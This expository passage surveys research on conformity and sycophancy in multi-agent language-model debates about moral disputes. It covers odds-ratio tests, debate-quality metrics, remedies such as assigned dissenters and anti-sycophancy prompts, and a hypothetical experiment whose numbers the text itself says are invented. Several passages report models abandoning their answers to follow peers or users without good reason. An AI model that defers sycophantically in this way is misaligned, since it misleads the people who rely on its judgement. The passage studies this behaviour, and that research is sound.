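Researchers can test whether the arguments affect a model's answer by showing it its peers' verdicts without the reasons. Batra and colleagues compared messages containing only the peers' answers with messages containing only their reasoning. They measured the odds of the peer's answer relative to the model's own earlier one. For Qwen3.5-9B, answers alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8 and reasoning alone by about 3.7. On questions about values and moral judgement, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the two effects combined in all three models tested.

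The models were therefore doing more than counting votes. But deleting the line that states an answer doesn't hide the answer, because the argument usually shows which side it supports. This measure also treats bad arguments the same as good ones.

Reversing the speaking order shows whether the verdict depends on who went first, as it did in the round-robin debates on Reddit disputes. A message's position in the prompt seems to matter much less than who it is attributed to. When Batra and colleagues moved a message, the odds of the model giving the answer in it changed by about 3 per cent at most. Those odds rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 when they relabelled a peer's message as the model's own and left the text unchanged. A verdict that stays the same when the speaking order is reversed may still not rest on good reasons, because two models with the same leaning will agree in either order.

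Researchers can also tell the model that a majority favours one side, then repeat the test with the other side. Suppose a model clears the man in the Disneyland dispute half of the time when it answers alone. If an invented majority for clearing him raises this to 80 per cent, and an equally large majority for blaming him lowers it to 20 per cent, the model is following the majority. If only the first majority has an effect, following the majority can't be the whole explanation. The model might have noticed something in the post that counts against blaming him, or the first majority might have brought out a bias in his favour.

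### Better arguments and new cases

A more direct test is to swap which side has the stronger arguments. One version of the debate gives a strong case for blaming the man and a weak case for clearing him, and the other version reverses this. A model should change its verdict between versions if it responds to reasons, but not if it follows its own leaning or the majority.

It is hard to judge which argument is stronger without first deciding who is right. Earlier researchers had measured how 200 of the arguments in Batra and colleagues' question set affected human readers, but people can find a bad argument persuasive. Some defects are easier to establish. For example, an argument that relies on a promise the post never mentions is worse than one that relies only on the post, whatever the right verdict is. A test that compared two such arguments of equal length could show whether models reject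 false premises, but not whether they give true ones the right weight.

If a model changed its verdict because of a principle, it should also apply that principle to other cases. A model that clears a man because nobody has to pay for a partner's holiday should also clear a woman who refuses to pay for her boyfriend's skiing trip. The test works best on a fresh copy of the model that sees the principle and the new case but not the debate. Passing would show that the model can apply the principle consistently, but not that the principle is correct.

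Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, ran a similar test without a debate. They wrote male and female versions of 472 moral scenarios in Chinese. GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model Ernie made the same choice in both versions 96 per cent of the time, Gemini Pro 92 per cent and another Chinese model, ChatGLM, 87 per cent. ChatGLM advised a businessman to spend his remaining money on saving his company, and a businesswoman to spend hers on luxuries. Chance probably explains some of the differences between versions, because ChatGLM made the same choice three times running in only 56 per cent of the unchanged scenarios.

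### Debates with assigned sides

The same study includes an early set of moral debates between language models. One model chose between two actions, and the software then assigned the rejected action to a second model, with instructions to be completely firm. Both models were instructed to stick to their sides until the debate ended. The first model was then told to step out of the debate and make a final choice.

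The number of changed choices measures how well a model's first choice withstands a determined opponent. It doesn't measure convergence, because the opponent was not free to change its position. It also doesn't separate persuasion from inconsistency, because Liu and colleagues had no self-reflection control for models like ChatGLM. The models' ratings of their own firmness could not replace that control. Ernie rated itself extremely certain of only 3 per cent of its choices, yet it made the same choice three times in a row in 98 per cent of scenarios.

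One advantage of assigning sides is that the advocate's disagreement is not itself evidence, because the advocate would have defended either side. A listener who knows this has only the arguments to go on. To use this advantage, researchers would have to tell the first model how they chose the sides and have the advocate argue for each side in separate runs. Liu and colleagues always had the advocate argue against the model's first choice.

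### Scoring a debate without an answer key

The framework that Pitre and colleagues developed at Virginia Tech scores a single debate, whereas the tests discussed so far compare several versions of one. In each round, every agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model grades the agent's justification from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average change in position between consecutive rounds, with each change multiplied by that grade. Responsiveness, described earlier, measures movement towards the group.

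For unequal influence, an agent earns credit whenever another moves towards its previous position, again weighted by the grade. If p stands for the agents' shares of all the credit, H for the entropy of those shares and A for the number of agents, then

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) ÷ log A

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. If three agents have shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the result is 0.42.

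Premature agreement lowers a score called balance. It depends on the spread of positions, measured by their standard deviation:

balance = (1 − largest fall in one round ÷ total fall) × (1 − reversals ÷ (rounds − 2))

A reversal is a switch between narrowing and widening disagreement. Balance is 0 if the spread falls from 1.5 to 0 in a single round, and 0.67 if it falls by 0.5 in each of three rounds. Two further scores describe the outcome. One measures whether any agent would prefer to change its final position, and the other measures whether the agents are more satisfied than at the start.

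Pitre and colleagues tested the scores by deliberately making debates go wrong. Among GPT-4o agents discussing politics, the engagement score fell by 81 per cent when agents refused to change their positions, and the responsiveness score fell by 79 per cent when they ignored one another. A domineering agent reduced the score for equal influence by 83 per cent, and early agreement reduced the balance score by 76 per cent. The most relevant failure here is agreement without evidence, which reduced engagement by 64 per cent but responsiveness by only 31 per cent.

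Human raters also compared pairs of debates on politics and city planning. The average of the four process scores predicted which debate they preferred in 70 to 75 per cent of comparisons, depending on the topic and the models. A language model acting as judge agreed with the raters in 56 to 63 per cent, and predictions based on whether the agents had reached consensus agreed with them in 51 to 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the raters were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, so their choices show that the formulas capture those qualities, but not whether debates with those qualities reach better verdicts.

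Debates on 100 exam questions provide some evidence. When the first majority was wrong, debates that scored high for discussion quality ended with the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those that scored low. Better discussion may not have caused the corrections, since having a right answer that is easy to explain could lead to both. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest scores.

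The framework is poorly suited to cases where a good argument persuades the others immediately. Suppose one agent notices that the man had promised the trip, and the others immediately accept that this changes the verdict. Balance would be 0 and asymmetry close to 1, the same as if the others had given in to a bully.

### Remedies for conformity

Some researchers try to prevent conformity instead of detecting it. The simplest way is to use models from different makers. In the Virginia Tech debates on politics, mixed groups scored 0.20 for balance, compared with 0.12 for single-model groups, so the mixed groups came to agree more gradually. But influence was slightly less equal in the mixed groups. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that one model in a mixed group defers to another only under specific conditions, not according to a fixed hierarchy,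 so developers can't assume that the better model will lead.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two remedies with five copies of a model. The first is a varied start, in which the model answers ten times and software picks the five answers that differ most from one another. The second is stated confidence, in which the copies are trained to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 and to take one another's ratings into account. The table averages the eight published accuracy scores for each model. Two of those scores cover parts of a larger test whose score is also among the eight.

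| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote without debate | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate with a varied start | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with stated confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

A varied start raised the share of questions on which at least one copy began with the right answer from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama. Accuracy rose by only about one point over a vote, so the groups seldom used the extra right answers. Stated confidence helped more, but the training rewards a copy for being sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, and nobody can give that reward for a verdict on the Disneyland trip.

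Hiding the peers' identities has mixed effects. The models Soffer tested followed unlabelled peers less often than peers from their own group, but more often than peers from another group. Names made little difference to the Llama model that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested once a closing line had stated that all the peers agreed. Hiding which earlier message is the model's own might have a larger effect, because the models Batra tested responded strongly to messages labelled as their own.

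Assigning a dissenter has the largest measured effect. A single peer with the right answer almost stopped Llama from giving way. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that dissent worked across different ways of presenting the peers' arguments, while protective prompts did not. Their dissenter had the right answer, but on a moral question researchers could only assign one to oppose whatever the majority held, which would protect mistaken minorities as well as correct ones.

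Prompts against sycophancy can make a model resist a user for longer. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), giving the model a third-person persona raised its score for how long it resisted by up to 63.8 per cent in debates. When the user made unethical requests, combining the persona with an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic raised the score by up to 28 per cent.

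In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) instead rewrite the question when agents stall, swap answers, or adopt a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation. A specially trained model writes the clearer prompt. They report 7 to 30 per cent less sycophancy, partly because the debates were shorter. On 100 everyday moral cases with accepted answers, accuracy rose from 52 to 70 per cent for three Llama 3 agents, but only from 77 to 78 per cent for three GPT agents.

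In one of these cases, the question is whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The accepted answer is no, and the rewritten prompt nearly gives it away with an instruction to consider damage to the machine and whether the act shows negligence. The rewriting model had learned from examples with known answers, and Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single correct answer. On a disputed question, whoever trained the rewriter would decide which considerations the agents should notice.

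Reducing sycophancy may not prevent convergence. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to make it less likely to agree with a stated view, but groups of the altered models still came to write similar text.

### When resistance prevents correction

Most of these remedies make models less willing to change their answers, including wrong ones. Yao and colleagues contrast critical thinking in a debate with two failures, echoing others and stubbornly holding a position. A remedy for echoing can make models stubborn.

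Hao and colleagues measured this trade-off on exam questions. They took the 20% of GPT-4o's answers most likely to change to a peer's and told the copies that gave them to judge independently. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to find copies that were right but at high risk of being misled, and gave a similar instruction only to those, harmful adoptions fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6.

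In moral debates, where nobody knows that, a lower rate of conformity is not an improvement in itself.

### A design for one dilemma

One experiment can combine several of these published controls. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, judge the Disneyland dispute and must decide either that the man is at fault or that no one is.

Each model first judges the post alone many times, and the researchers save some of its answers for each verdict. Model B then reads one of model A's saved answers, either the verdict alone or with its full argument, and gives its own verdict. In the no-peer control, B receives the same prompt, including the announcement of a debate, but no message from A. B has not answered earlier in this conversation, so it has no previous verdict to stick to. The researchers run every condition 200 times and then repeat everything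 with the roles swapped, which takes 2,000 runs, not counting those that produced the saved answers.

For each of the three explanations of agreement, the table shows how often the second speaker would say that no one is at fault if that explanation alone were true.

| What the second speaker has read | Shared leanings | Mutual influence | Good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 80% | 50% | 50% |
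| Verdict only: no one at fault | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Verdict only: the man at fault | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| Full argument: no one at fault | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Full argument: the man at fault | 80% | 20% | 45% |

If agreement comes from shared leanings, nothing the second speaker reads changes its verdict. Both models clear the man 80 per cent of the time, so they would match in 68 per cent of runs (0.8² + 0.2²) without reading each other. If it comes from mutual influence, the second speaker follows whichever verdict it reads, with or without an argument, so the first speaker largely decides the outcome. If it comes from good reasons, reading a verdict alone has little effect, but the argument for one side has a large effect whichever model gives it, and the argument for the other side has almost none.

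A real experiment would probably produce a mixture. With 200 runs, a figure near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 5-point gaps in the last column could be chance, but the rise from 50 to 85 is too large to be. The result would apply only to this dispute until researchers repeated the experiment on many others.

The pattern in the last column could also arise because both models are persuaded by the same bad argument. To test this, the researchers could replace the successful argument with one of the same length that relies on a claim the post contradicts, such as that the girlfriend had offered to pay for the whole trip. If the false version worked equally well, the models were not checking the argument against the post. If it failed, the researchers could test whether the models apply the original reason consistently to new cases.

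None of these patterns would show that the man did nothing wrong. Two models that lean the same way may have learned a moral truth or a common prejudice, and a model that copies its peer may be copying a correct verdict. Even a model that responds to a good reason has read only the man's account, and something his girlfriend could add might outweigh that reason. The argument also depends on a moral premise, such as that people may refuse an expensive holiday their partner really wants. The experiment varies whether the second speaker reads that premise, but it can't test whether the premise is true. To calculate how much the models' agreement should raise the odds that the verdict is right, researchers would need to know how often equally persuasive arguments lead models to wrong verdicts, which they can't measure without already knowing which verdicts are right.
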